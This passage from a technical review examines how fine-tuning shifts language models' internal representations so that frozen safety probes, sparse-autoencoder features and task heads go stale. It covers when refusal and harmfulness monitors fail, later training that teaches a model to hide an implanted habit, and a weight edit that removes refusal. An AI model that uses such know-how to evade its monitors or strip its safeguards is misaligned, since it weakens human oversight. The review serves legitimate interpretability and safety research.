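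The transfer partly worked. Adding the base model's direction to an intermediate version of the model, which had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with Duan's benchmark, where the refusal monitor was the most stable of the four. First, Duan started from chat models that had already learned to refuse, whereas the base model in the steering experiment refused only 21% of harmful requests. Second, Duan's probe classifies prompts, while Du and colleagues tested what drives the model's response. Maruyama and Pace found a gap between the two in Olmo. Directions from late in pretraining separated harmful from harmless prompts in the finished chat model, but steering with them had only a modest effect on its refusals. A probe may therefore still detect harmful requests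 after training has changed how the model acts on that information.

### Size and kind of update

The size of an update doesn't explain the results. Training on 800,000 samples left Tsatsos's probes almost unaffected, while small adapters caused large losses in nearly half of Duan's cells.

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave chat models unusual habits, such as subtle self-promotion, by training them on about 40,000 synthetic documents describing an AI with that habit. Before this training, they fitted probes to true and false statements about unrelated topics, such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. Afterward, they applied the frozen probes to the altered models.

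For one habit on Qwen3-14B, they varied the rank of the LoRA adapter. With statements in chat format, AUC was 0.835 at rank 64 and 0.813 at rank 256, so four times as many trained parameters made little difference. (Rank limits the form that an update can take, though, and not how far the weights move.)

How the researchers applied the training mattered more. They compared three methods, using the same documents and adapter rank for each. Averaged over four habits, AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.899 when they trained the chat model directly. It fell only to 0.949 when they trained the adapter on the base model and then added it to the chat model, which they call grafting. It fell only to 0.970 when they trained the chat model directly but put a tag at the start of every training document. The tag probably taught the model to confine the new material to tagged text, and it also weakened the habit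 that the documents were meant to instil.

How far the model is into its training may also matter. Other runs with Dingeto's small models last 3,000 steps, so 1,500 further steps could be a large part of such a model's training. In Olmo, the early directions also transferred worse to the finished model than the later ones did. Representations may change less as pretraining goes on. If so, a probe's fall to chance in a small model early in training is weak evidence about how probes would fare in a model trained for much longer.

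### Prompt format and position

Duan's benchmark, which had the large losses, is also the only one of the three whose probes read chat-formatted prompts. Tsatsos used raw text, and Du and colleagues fitted their truth probes on bare statements. Nutter and colleagues scored the same statements in four formats, before and after training the chat models directly on documents about PRISM-4, an invented AI.

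| Format | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Llama-3.3-70B before | Llama-3.3-70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1.000 | 0.98 | 1.000 | 0.964 |
| Chat, no system prompt | 0.978 | 0.899 | 0.982 | 0.939 |
| Chat, generic system prompt | 0.975 | 0.893 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| Chat, PRISM-4 system prompt | 0.966 | 0.871 | 0.984 | 0.944 |

On Qwen3-14B, the loss was about four times as large in chat format as on plain statements. On Llama-3.3-70B, it was between 0.03 and 0.05 in every format.

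Nutter and colleagues fitted their probes on plain statements, so the probes had less margin in chat format from the start. This is a simpler explanation of the Qwen result than the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model handles chats, especially since the training material was ordinary documents, not chats. The perfect AUC in the plain format also suggests that the test reused the statements the probes were fitted on. Neither problem applies to Duan, who fitted and tested the probes in the same chat format and kept the test prompts separate. Format may therefore contribute to the disagreement between the studies, but this experiment is weak evidence that it does.

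Some evidence suggests that the probe's position in the text matters too. In a small comparison of 12 cells, Duan found that probes on the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. Fine-tuning directly trains the model to produce particular responses, so the states at response tokens may move further.

### The monitored concept, and training aimed at it

Some of the disagreement disappears when we compare probes for the same concept. Tsatsos's probes and Duan's refusal monitor both used XSTest, and both lost little performance. The other probes that transferred successfully were for truth and general harmfulness. None of the studies that moved probes from a base model to its successors tested a personal-data probe, the kind that failed most often in Duan's benchmark.

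Duan suggests that personal-data probes are fragile because the concept is narrow. The model may encode a fine surface detail, such as whether a text contains an actual phone number, along directions in which activations vary little, and fine-tuning can easily displace these directions. Duan did not test this. Other results suggest that narrow concepts don't necessarily move further than broad ones. In Tsatsos's models, unrelated directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, and in Olmo the directions for seven categories of harm shifted at the same points in training. If most directions move by similar amounts, whether a probe keeps working depends more on how well it separated its classes to begin with and on how much unrelated variation the movement adds to its scores. Consistent with this, the personal-data probes started with the lowest AUC of the four.

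A further possibility is that training damages a probe when it targets the behaviour being monitored. Duan's results on this are mixed:

- Harmful-request probes fit the idea. They degraded mainly under safety training and lost only 0.017 under privacy training.
- Personal-data probes don't fit it well. In the repair tests they lost between 0.13 and 0.15 under each of three updates, which included safety training as well as privacy training.
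- Refusal probes were stable, although three of the seven fine-tuned conditions used safety data.

So targeted training may increase the risk for some monitors, but it is neither necessary for a failure nor enough to cause one.

Training that targets the monitored property also makes the result harder to interpret. Nutter and colleagues used their truth probes to separate statements about real things, such as penicillin, from statements about fictional or made-up ones. Training on the documents lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B.

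The drop on Qwen may reflect a stale probe or a change in the model itself, since the model's answers also changed. Before training, the probability it gave to "real" was 87 percentage points higher for real things than for made-up ones, and afterwards the gap was 31 points. Later training, meant to teach the model to hide its habit, brought the gap back to about 56 points and raised the probe's AUC to 0.91, higher than at the start. The probe may therefore have been accurately reading internal states that had become worse at separating real things from made-up ones. AUC can't distinguish between these explanations, because it compares the probe's scores with labels that describe the world. If the model now represents an invented company as real, an accurate reading of its states counts as an error.

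## When a feature keeps its place but comes to mean something else

Repurposing happens when an existing feature starts responding to different inputs. It is hard to study with a single probe, because one score can't show which of a network's many features has changed. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which have thousands of outputs, one for each feature in their dictionary. Researchers train an autoencoder on a model before an update, freeze it, and apply it to the updated model.

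### A frozen dictionary on an updated model

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder calculates how active each feature is for a given activation x, and the decoder rebuilds x from the active features. In the common TopK version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists the feature strengths, x̂ is the reconstruction, and the b terms are fixed offsets. TopK keeps the largest k values and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Freezing the dictionary fixes these directions, so an update to the model can only change which features are active, how strongly, and how much of x the reconstruction misses.

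In 2024, researchers found that dictionaries trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also reconstructed the chat versions' activations well, except for a few unusually large ones. These made up under 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Base-model dictionaries failed altogether on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose weights differed from the base weights much more than in the other models. The researchers took the successes as a sign that chat training often changes a model's internal states very little.

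A course project from the same period, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested whether individual features still activated on the same tokens. It correlated each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning, for a sample of up to 1,000 features per model. The mean correlation was 0.958 for a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on maths, but only 0.39 for a Gemma 2B fine-tuned for chat and then on Python code. On the Gemma model, the frozen dictionary's reconstructions were much worse than using the average activation every time. Even so, about a tenth of the sampled features had correlations above 0.8, though this could be noise, according to the write-up.

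The Mistral result is good evidence that most features kept their meaning on ordinary text. But the project didn't test the models on maths problems, so it would have missed features that changed only there.

### Different features on the same tokens

Galichin and colleagues ran a larger test on six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features at three depths in each model, with 100 features active per token. Applying the dictionaries to chat conversations instead of web text, still on the base model, increased the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The total increase was only 7–8%, and most of it came from the new text.

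The researchers checked whether the dictionaries transferred only because the activations had hardly changed. They ran the same web text through both versions of each model and kept only the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the dictionary's error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, so it captured something specific to the chat model.

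The two models often had different active features, though. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that means the two models shared between 18 and 67 of them. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts.

It is hard to know how much of the lost overlap is due to fine-tuning changing what the features mean. The researchers selected tokens on which the models diverged, so some loss was inevitable, and they don't report how much overlap would remain after a random change of the same size. TopK could also exaggerate the change, because a feature just above the cut-off drops out if its strength falls slightly.

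Even when training really changes which features an input activates, every feature may have kept its meaning, and the model may just be assessing the input differently. For example, a base model might treat a question on a web page as part of a forum thread, while a chat model treats it as a request to answer. A feature for "a request addressed to me" would then be active only in the chat model, though it means the same thing in both. To distinguish this from repurposing, researchers need to compare the whole range of inputs that activate the feature before and after training.

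### The refusal features

To look more closely at refusal in Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues first computed the chat model's refusal direction from harmful and harmless instructions. They then ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active the features were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 features appeared in the top 64 of both rankings.

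Next, they combined each set of 64 into the closest possible match to the refusal direction and tested both combinations on the chat model.

| Test on the chat model | Features ranked on the chat model | Features ranked on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts after removing the combined direction | about 10% | about 70% |
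| Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

Only the features ranked on the chat model controlled refusal effectively. All of them came from a dictionary trained on the base model, so the chat model was refusing at least partly through directions that the base model already used for something.

The case for repurposing has several gaps. A cosine of 0.51 leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and some of the remainder could be new. The chat model also received its usual chat template, while the base model received a bare instruction followed by a line break. The researchers read the states at the last token of each prompt, so some of the difference between the two rankings may come from the format. A feature outside the base model's top 64 could still have been fairly active on harmful instructions. The paper doesn't describe what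 the other 59 features responded to in the base model, so their old meaning is unclear. The paper also covers only one behaviour in one model.

### High similarity with different features underneath

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) directly compared activations and features in Gemma 3 1B IT, a small chat-trained model, with those in four fine-tuned copies. Chopra trained three of the copies on 2,000 examples each and the fourth, for tool calling, on 50. The table compares each copy with the original at layer 22, on the same held-out text.

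| Training task | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths word problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Activations can change substantially and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 to their old values. Suppose that every activation has a part of length 10 that is identical for all inputs and a part of length 2 that depends on the input. If fine-tuning replaces the second part with one of equal length at right angles to it, the cosine between the old and new activations is 100/104, or 0.96, even though nothing that distinguished one input from another is still in its old place. Chopra computes the cosine without subtracting the average activation, so we can't tell how much of the similarity comes from a common part like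 this.

The dictionary has the opposite weakness. It sets weak features to zero, so a small movement can switch a feature on or off. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) found that quantization alone changed a model's features, even with the dictionary frozen. Chopra's figures would be easier to interpret alongside a similar baseline from an update that isn't meant to teach the model anything.

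To find out which features had changed, Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. Pushing the original activations along these directions switched some features on or off, and a language model sorted the most affected ones into categories. Code features accounted for 5 of the 20 listed at layer 22 after maths training, and 4 of the 10 listed after logical inference, although neither task involves programming. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning also disrupts features unrelated to the task. These counts are small, and they come from pushing activations artificially instead of directly comparing the original and fine-tuned models.

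I would put less weight on another of Chopra's conclusions, that safety training is unusual in disrupting early layers most.

The paper reports 30 affected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the analysis lists ten features for each direction it selects, so the comparison is only between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), by contrast, found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features tied to specific abilities. The two results are compatible if the largest changes occur in relevant features and smaller ones spread to others.

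Overlap between directions could explain the spread, since training that strengthens one feature may also affect its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Minegishi and colleagues tested a related idea on Gemma-2 2B. They took a training set that mixed secure and insecure examples and removed the half closest to the model's toxic features. Misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than removing the same number of examples at random produced.

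All this makes repurposing harder to detect than relocation. A relocation large enough to matter lowers an old probe's accuracy across most inputs, but repurposing can leave the usual measures almost unchanged:

- Reconstruction error can stay low because a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions can rebuild many different activations. A low error means that the old features are still sufficient to describe the states, but each feature may respond to different inputs.
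- Cosine similarity can stay high because of whatever all the activations have in common.
- A stored test set only helps if it includes the inputs whose treatment has changed. In the earlier weapons example, a test set without any history questions would have shown exactly the same AUC and error rates as before.

### The case for new features

A rival account holds that fine-tuning creates new features. Its main evidence comes from crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once. A crosscoder gives each input one set of feature strengths, f_j(x), but gives every feature j a separate direction in each model:

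ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference is often wrong. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard training method made look chat-only in Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model. The method penalises long directions, so it can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. It can also represent the same concept by combining other base features.

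Keeping only the strongest activations, without penalising length, removed most of these errors. The remaining chat-only features included several triggers for refusal and one that activated on false statements by the user. Another activated on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?"

These features also affected behaviour. The researchers added the more chat-specific half of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed half the gap to the chat model's normal predictions over the first nine tokens they measured. Adding the less specific half closed 6% of it.

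Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate on different inputs. Suppose a direction responds to stage directions in the base model and to harmful requests in the chat model. A single feature can't describe both patterns, because its activation f_j(x) is the same for both models. The crosscoder needs a separate feature for the harmful requests, with little or no base direction, so the repurposed direction looks new.

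Dictionary size also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a toy model with known shared and exclusive factors. One statistical pattern associated with model-exclusive features appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, and disappeared when it had 4,096 entries for 450 factors.

### What would decide between the two accounts

One useful test of a direction that seems new is to add it to the model from before fine-tuning. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delta-Crosscoder* with models deliberately given unusual habits or beliefs. Their crosscoder, which concentrates on differences between the two models, found features that influenced the trained behaviour in all ten cases. As a control, they ran it on two identical copies of one model. Every feature intended to capture differences was almost equally strong in both copies,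 so the method doesn't seem to find differences where there are none.

One of the altered models had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The original model rejected this claim, but accepted it once the researchers added the feature's direction. Directions from models trained on bad advice made the original models give harmful answers. The direction from a model trained to prefer cats had a less specific effect, mostly making the original model talk more about animals in general.

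Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment result as evidence that the original model had a normally inactive capability. That may be right, but the experiment only shows that the later layers respond to the direction when someone inserts it. The original model may never produce the direction by itself.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found almost the reverse. They identified a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B and added it to a reasoning model fine-tuned from that base. This made the reasoning model backtrack, or abandon a line of reasoning and return to an earlier step, but adding the same direction to the base model did not have this effect. The direction already existed in the base model, and fine-tuning changed what the later layers did with it.

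So researchers need to compare two things before and after training: which inputs activate a direction, and how the direction affects the model's behaviour. For the first, they could search a large and varied collection of text for inputs that activate the direction in the old model. If they found no coherent pattern, the feature would probably be new. If they found a clear pattern that differed from the one in the new model, fine-tuning would have repurposed the feature. If they found the same pattern but weaker, that would suggest fine-tuning had only amplified it.

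The search would need to use the same prompt format for both models and to draw on several dictionaries. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* notes that dictionaries trained on identical data from different random seeds learn substantially different features, so a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control that separates the effect of new data from that of new weights. Researchers fine-tune the old dictionary first on the old model with the new data, then on the new model with the old data, and finally on the new model with the new data. Features that appear only in the final stage probably come from the model's fine-tuning.

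None of these experiments combines all of these controls. The evidence for repurposing is fairly good for refusal and backtracking, but the crosscoder results don't settle whether any feature is entirely new. The distinction matters for frozen readers because a repurposed feature changes what an old probe measures, while a new feature with its own direction may hardly affect the probe.

### A change of meaning without training

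A reading can also change meaning while the weights stay the same. Language models can take on different characters, or personas, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the helpful assistant as the one they typically default to. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness from the default assistant and from the same model prompted to adopt other personas. The direction for the same trait depended on the persona, and the differences corresponded to differences in how well probes worked. The paper warns that probes may deteriorate as a model moves away from its standard persona. Because the weights do not change, comparing two versions of the model would not reveal this problem.

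In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied the complementary case, in which the direction stays fixed but gives different readings for the same kinds of task. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks, used its choices to score each task, and fitted a linear probe to predict the scores. On unseen tasks, the predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual scores.

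They then applied the probe to 500 pairs of harmful and benign tasks, each with a response that carried out the request. On average, the harmful version scored 4.52 lower than the benign one under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under a prompt for an evil persona. A comparison probe on a separate text-embedding model kept scoring the harmful version lower, so the wording of the conversation doesn't easily explain the reversal. The original probe seems to track something closer to what the current persona prefers, though testing it only on the default assistant might have suggested that it detects harmless tasks.

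The personas did share some of this structure. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the assistant's probe predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. That correlation is weak, but a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences would have given a negative one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also found that directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour remained informative across pretraining checkpoints and later stages of training.

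Results for personas trained into the weights are mixed. Gilg and colleagues found that preference probes also transferred between fine-tuned characters in Llama-3.1-8B. But transfer was essentially zero in both directions between the default assistant and a fine-tuned sadistic persona in Qwen-3.5-122B. They suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different personas more separate, although the two experiments also differ in model family and personas.

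## Heads that belong to the system itself: learning one task after another

Probes and sparse autoencoders are attached to a network from outside, so their errors don't affect how well it works. Task heads and critics are part of the system, and their errors become wrong answers or wrong value estimates. Unlike an outside probe, a head can keep training with the encoder and adjust as the encoder changes, but that correction comes only from inputs that still appear in training.

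### Why old task heads fail

When a network with one head per task trains on a new task, the encoder that the old heads read from changes, and accuracy on the old tasks usually falls sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, although much of the information about the old tasks often survives.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, trained a small convolutional network on ten sets of ten image classes, one set after another. After each task, they fitted new heads for all the tasks on the current encoder. The new heads lost much less accuracy than the original ones, so most of the drop came from heads that no longer matched the representation. Rotating, shifting and uniformly rescaling the states back towards their original positions closed about half the accuracy gap between the original and new heads. The other half involved changes in the shape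 of the representation.

A new head can also do well by using general features that the network learned on other tasks. But new heads did better on a task after the network had trained on it than before, and some of that advantage remained through later tasks, so the network must have kept part of what it learned from the task itself.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, analyse the mechanism in a simplified model. The representation h is a sum of feature directions φ_i, each multiplied by its strength f_i on the current input, and a head w outputs ŷ = w · h. If the correct answer is y and the error is e = ŷ − y, one step of gradient descent on one input, with learning rate η, gives

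Δφ_i = −η e f_i w

Δw = −η e h

When a head trains jointly with its features, each active feature moves along the head's direction, and the head moves along the representation. The head follows the features as they move, which is called co-adaptation.

An old head w_A gets no such update while a new head w_B is training, but its reading of feature i, w_A · φ_i, still changes by −η e f_i (w_A · w_B). The change is zero if the feature is inactive on the new task's inputs, because f_i is then zero, or if the two heads are perpendicular. When many heads share an encoder, a feature has fewer available directions that are perpendicular to all of them, and Masip and colleagues found in simulations that adding heads increased forgetting.

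Inactive features are also less protected in practice than in the model. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, makes inactive features fade. In deeper encoders, a feature depends on several layers of shared weights, and the simulations showed some forgetting even when the tasks used entirely different features.

Masip and colleagues also examined a vision transformer that learned five tasks of two image classes each. They built replacement heads that followed the features to their new directions but kept the original weighting. These heads restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, which suggests that the features had mainly become weaker. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, because a newly fitted head, unlike the replacement heads, can amplify a weakened feature. The replacement heads also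 relied on a crosscoder's estimates of the features, which are approximate.

### Stored class averages

Some classifiers have no trained head. They store the average representation of each class, called its prototype, and assign a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. When the encoder changes, the representations of images from an old class move, but the stored average doesn't. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes how predictions become biased towards the most recent classes, and how a system that has not kept the old images, perhaps for privacy reasons, can't recompute the old averages.

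Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, first checked how much better prototypes could help. They recomputed the old prototypes from all the old training images, which a real system of this kind would not have. This recovered a major part of the lost accuracy, so the encoder could still tell the old classes apart. Their method then estimates the new positions without the old images:

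1. After training on a new task, freeze the new encoder and a copy of the encoder from before the task.
2. Run the new task's images through both, which gives pairs of old and new representations.
3. Fit a map p that minimises the average of ‖p(f_old(x)) − f_new(x)‖² over those images.
4. Replace every stored prototype P with p(P), and compute prototypes for the new classes directly.

The map carries old states forward to new ones, the reverse of a realignment map, which carries new states back to an old reader. It needs no labels. When the encoder was trained from scratch, a single linear layer worked better than a two-layer network (45.4% against 43.7% on one dataset). This may be because a linear map sends the average of a class exactly to the average of its mapped members, which a nonlinear map generally doesn't do.

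The table gives accuracy on all classes after ten tasks. The local-shift method, an earlier approach, moves each prototype by an amount estimated from how the new task's features moved.

| Dataset | Prototypes left in place | Local shifts | Learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 40.5% | 40.6% | 45.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 28.6% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| ImageNet100 | 44.0% | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained encoder | 53.4% | 53.3% | 62.9% |

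The learned map did about as well as keeping 20 old images per class to recompute the prototypes. Its main weakness is that it is trained only on images from the current task. If those images show only vehicles, they provide little evidence about how the directions that separate dog breeds have moved. Errors can also accumulate, because a prototype from the first of ten tasks passes through nine successive maps.

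Later methods update more than the class averages. Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*, describe AdaGauss, which also updates the spread of each class, and DPCR, which recalculates the classifier from stored class statistics. Their own method, BiCyc, trains two maps while the encoder is still learning, one from old states to new and one from new states to old. An extra loss penalises any change in a state after it passes through both maps, which discourages the maps from flattening weak directions. BiCyc improved accuracy for encoders trained from scratch but was only competitive for pretrained encoders on fine-grained classes. Its guarantees still hold only for the kinds of input in the current data. *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning* (2025) instead tries to prevent the drift by training on artificial substitutes for the old examples.

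Another option is to limit how far the weights can move. *STABLE* (Li, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) considers the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. If moving the weights by a distance r changes any class score by at most C·r, the margin can shrink by at most 2C·r, because the correct score may fall while the other rises. The optimizer sets a limit on r and pulls the weights back harder whenever they exceed it. After a sequence of 100 tasks, an ordinary LoRA adapter had an accuracy of 0.66%. With the drift limit it reached 73.1%, compared with 79.9% for an adapter trained on all the tasks together.

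### Good performance on a drifting representation

A system that keeps some old examples can go on training its heads on them. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, tested what this does to the representation. They trained an image network on 20 tasks of five classes each, and after every task ran the same held-out images from the first task through it. They compared four ways of training:

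- Plain training on each new task quickly destroyed performance on the old ones.
- Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, almost froze the representation, but the network then learned later tasks poorly.
- Learning without Forgetting, which trains the new model to match the old one's outputs, gave intermediate retention and intermediate drift.
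- Replay of 300 stored images per class kept old performance best, yet the representation of the first task drifted further with every new task.

Si and Qin used only one, very strong, penalty for elastic weight consolidation, so a milder one might have allowed more learning.

Replay gave a similar result in a recurrent network that learned 18 simple cognitive tasks. Accuracy on nearly every task stayed at 95% or more throughout. But the network's activity on the same trials had a correlation of only 0.59 between the start and end of the sequence.

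Much of the drift under replay looked like relocation. Si and Qin compared the pattern of similarities among the test images over time using CKA, a measure that ignores rotations and equals 1 when the pattern is unchanged. Beyond the first stage of the image network, CKA was 0.87 to 0.97 from one task to the next and still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. The activations for individual images changed much more. The output layer could follow these movements because it kept training on the stored images, but a frozen probe could not have followed them.

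Si and Qin then added a penalty to replay for moving the first task's activations away from their original values. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task intact, but they lowered accuracy on new tasks. Keeping a representation fixed so that an old head can still read it may therefore make a system worse at learning. It is unclear how much worse it has to be, since this penalty may have blocked useful changes that a better-designed one would allow.

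Brains seem to face the same problem. In their review, van der Veldt and colleagues report drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, zebrafish and humans, generally fastest in the hippocampus and slower in sensory and motor areas. Some codes stay remarkably stable, such as the spatial codes of bats on fixed flight routes. Drift may arise because synapses form and disappear all the time, even without learning, or because continued learning moves the brain among solutions that work equally well. It may also come from repairs to old memories after new learning disturbs them. Van der Veldt and colleagues favour a mixture of these explanations and regard drift as a by-product of balancing stability with learning, not as what prevents forgetting. The evidence on how new learning affects drift is still mixed. Additional tasks sped it up in artificial networks, but new environments slowed it in mice.

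### Fast changes in behaviour, slow changes in representation

Without replay, a model may stop using an ability long before the representation behind it decays. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, using an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand in six interchangeable ways, much like synonyms. They trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six.

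At first, half of the expansions the model produced were ones that fine-tuning had removed, but that share quickly fell to nearly zero. When the removed expansions appeared in a prompt, the model still treated them as equivalent to the ones it kept, and this ability began to decline only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate η. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, its movement after t steps is proportional to ηt, so the number of steps needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the updates are random, they partly cancel, so the movement is proportional to η√t and the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues found 1/η scaling for behaviour and 1/η² scaling for representation. At a learning rate ten times lower, behaviour would take about ten times as long to change,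 and representation about a hundred times as long.

Two further experiments support the view that noise causes the slow change. When the researchers altered the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of outputs that were already very unlikely, the representation decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed the decay, and a strong enough pull prevented it, with little effect on the change in behaviour.

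A model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English showed a similar but less dramatic separation. It stopped producing French long before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. Until then, retraining on French brought the language back almost immediately. In two real coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, the separation appeared only in some cases.

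These results are compatible with Duan's finding that small fine-tunes often damage frozen probes, because Luo and colleagues always compared inputs within the same version of the model or fitted a new probe to each version. If the whole representation had moved to different coordinates, their measures would not have detected it. An old probe can therefore fail on a representation that is intact in their sense.

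### Critics and reward models

A critic that shares an encoder with the policy is much like a head in sequential learning, because it adapts along with the features only on situations the system still encounters. The studies above concern classifiers and language models, so applying their findings to critics is an inference.

In a toy example, situations X and Y have the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the critic's weights are (5, −5), so it correctly values X at 5 and Y at −5. Suppose further training of the policy swaps the two coordinates and the system no longer visits Y. X is now (0, 1), so the critic wrongly values it at −5 until training on new rewards raises the second weight to 5. Y is now (1, 0), so the critic values it at 5 both before and after that correction. Y's true value is still −5, but the system no longer receives the rewards from Y that would correct the error.

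Real situations share features, so correcting the critic on situations the system still visits can also correct it on Y. This happens if one linear change has moved all the states and the visited situations span every direction that Y uses. The risk of error is greatest for situations that depend on features the system no longer encounters, or when drift has moved the states of different situations in different ways.

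One of the tests by Luo and colleagues comes close to this case. At each stage of fine-tuning, they fitted a new probe using only expansions that were still in the training data, then tested it on the removed ones. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect for a long time, then fell as the slow drift set in. So even a reader kept up to date on current inputs can fail on abandoned ones. The drop could mean either that the information had disappeared or that it had moved only for the removed expansions. By the end, the model relearned most of the removed rules no faster than a new network would, which suggests that the information had been lost.

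A shared head can also deteriorate even if the features don't drift. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) proves that when the overall size of a head's weights is limited, training on one task can strengthen the directions used for that task and weaken those needed for another. A critic could lose sensitivity to rarely visited situations this way.

The critic's overestimates may be corrected more often than its underestimates. If the critic overrates a situation, the policy may steer towards it, and the lower-than-expected reward will then correct the estimate. The policy may avoid a situation that the critic underrates, which would leave the error uncorrected. Replaying stored experience would help in both cases, as long as the old situations are kept.

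Representation drift does not change a reward model that has its own frozen network, so the critic learns from a fixed reward function. If the reward head instead read the policy's changing encoder, and no outside labels corrected it, drift could change the reward function.

### Steering directions written into the weights

Developers can also change a model's behaviour by editing its weights along a direction, and later training may affect that too. To remove refusal, for instance, they take a unit vector d that runs from harmless to harmful prompts and replace each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

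W′ = W − d dᵀ W

After this edit, the outputs of those matrices have no component along d. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, tested whether such edits survive ordinary fine-tuning. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for five chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

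| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Answer length with the edit for brevity, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Only about 0.1% of the supervised examples contained refusals, yet the models regained much of their tendency to refuse. Few of those examples worked against brevity, and the brevity edit lasted better on average. One model still lost it completely. The reinforcement learning runs used a separate reward model that gave harmful answers low scores. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two training methods because their data and settings differed.

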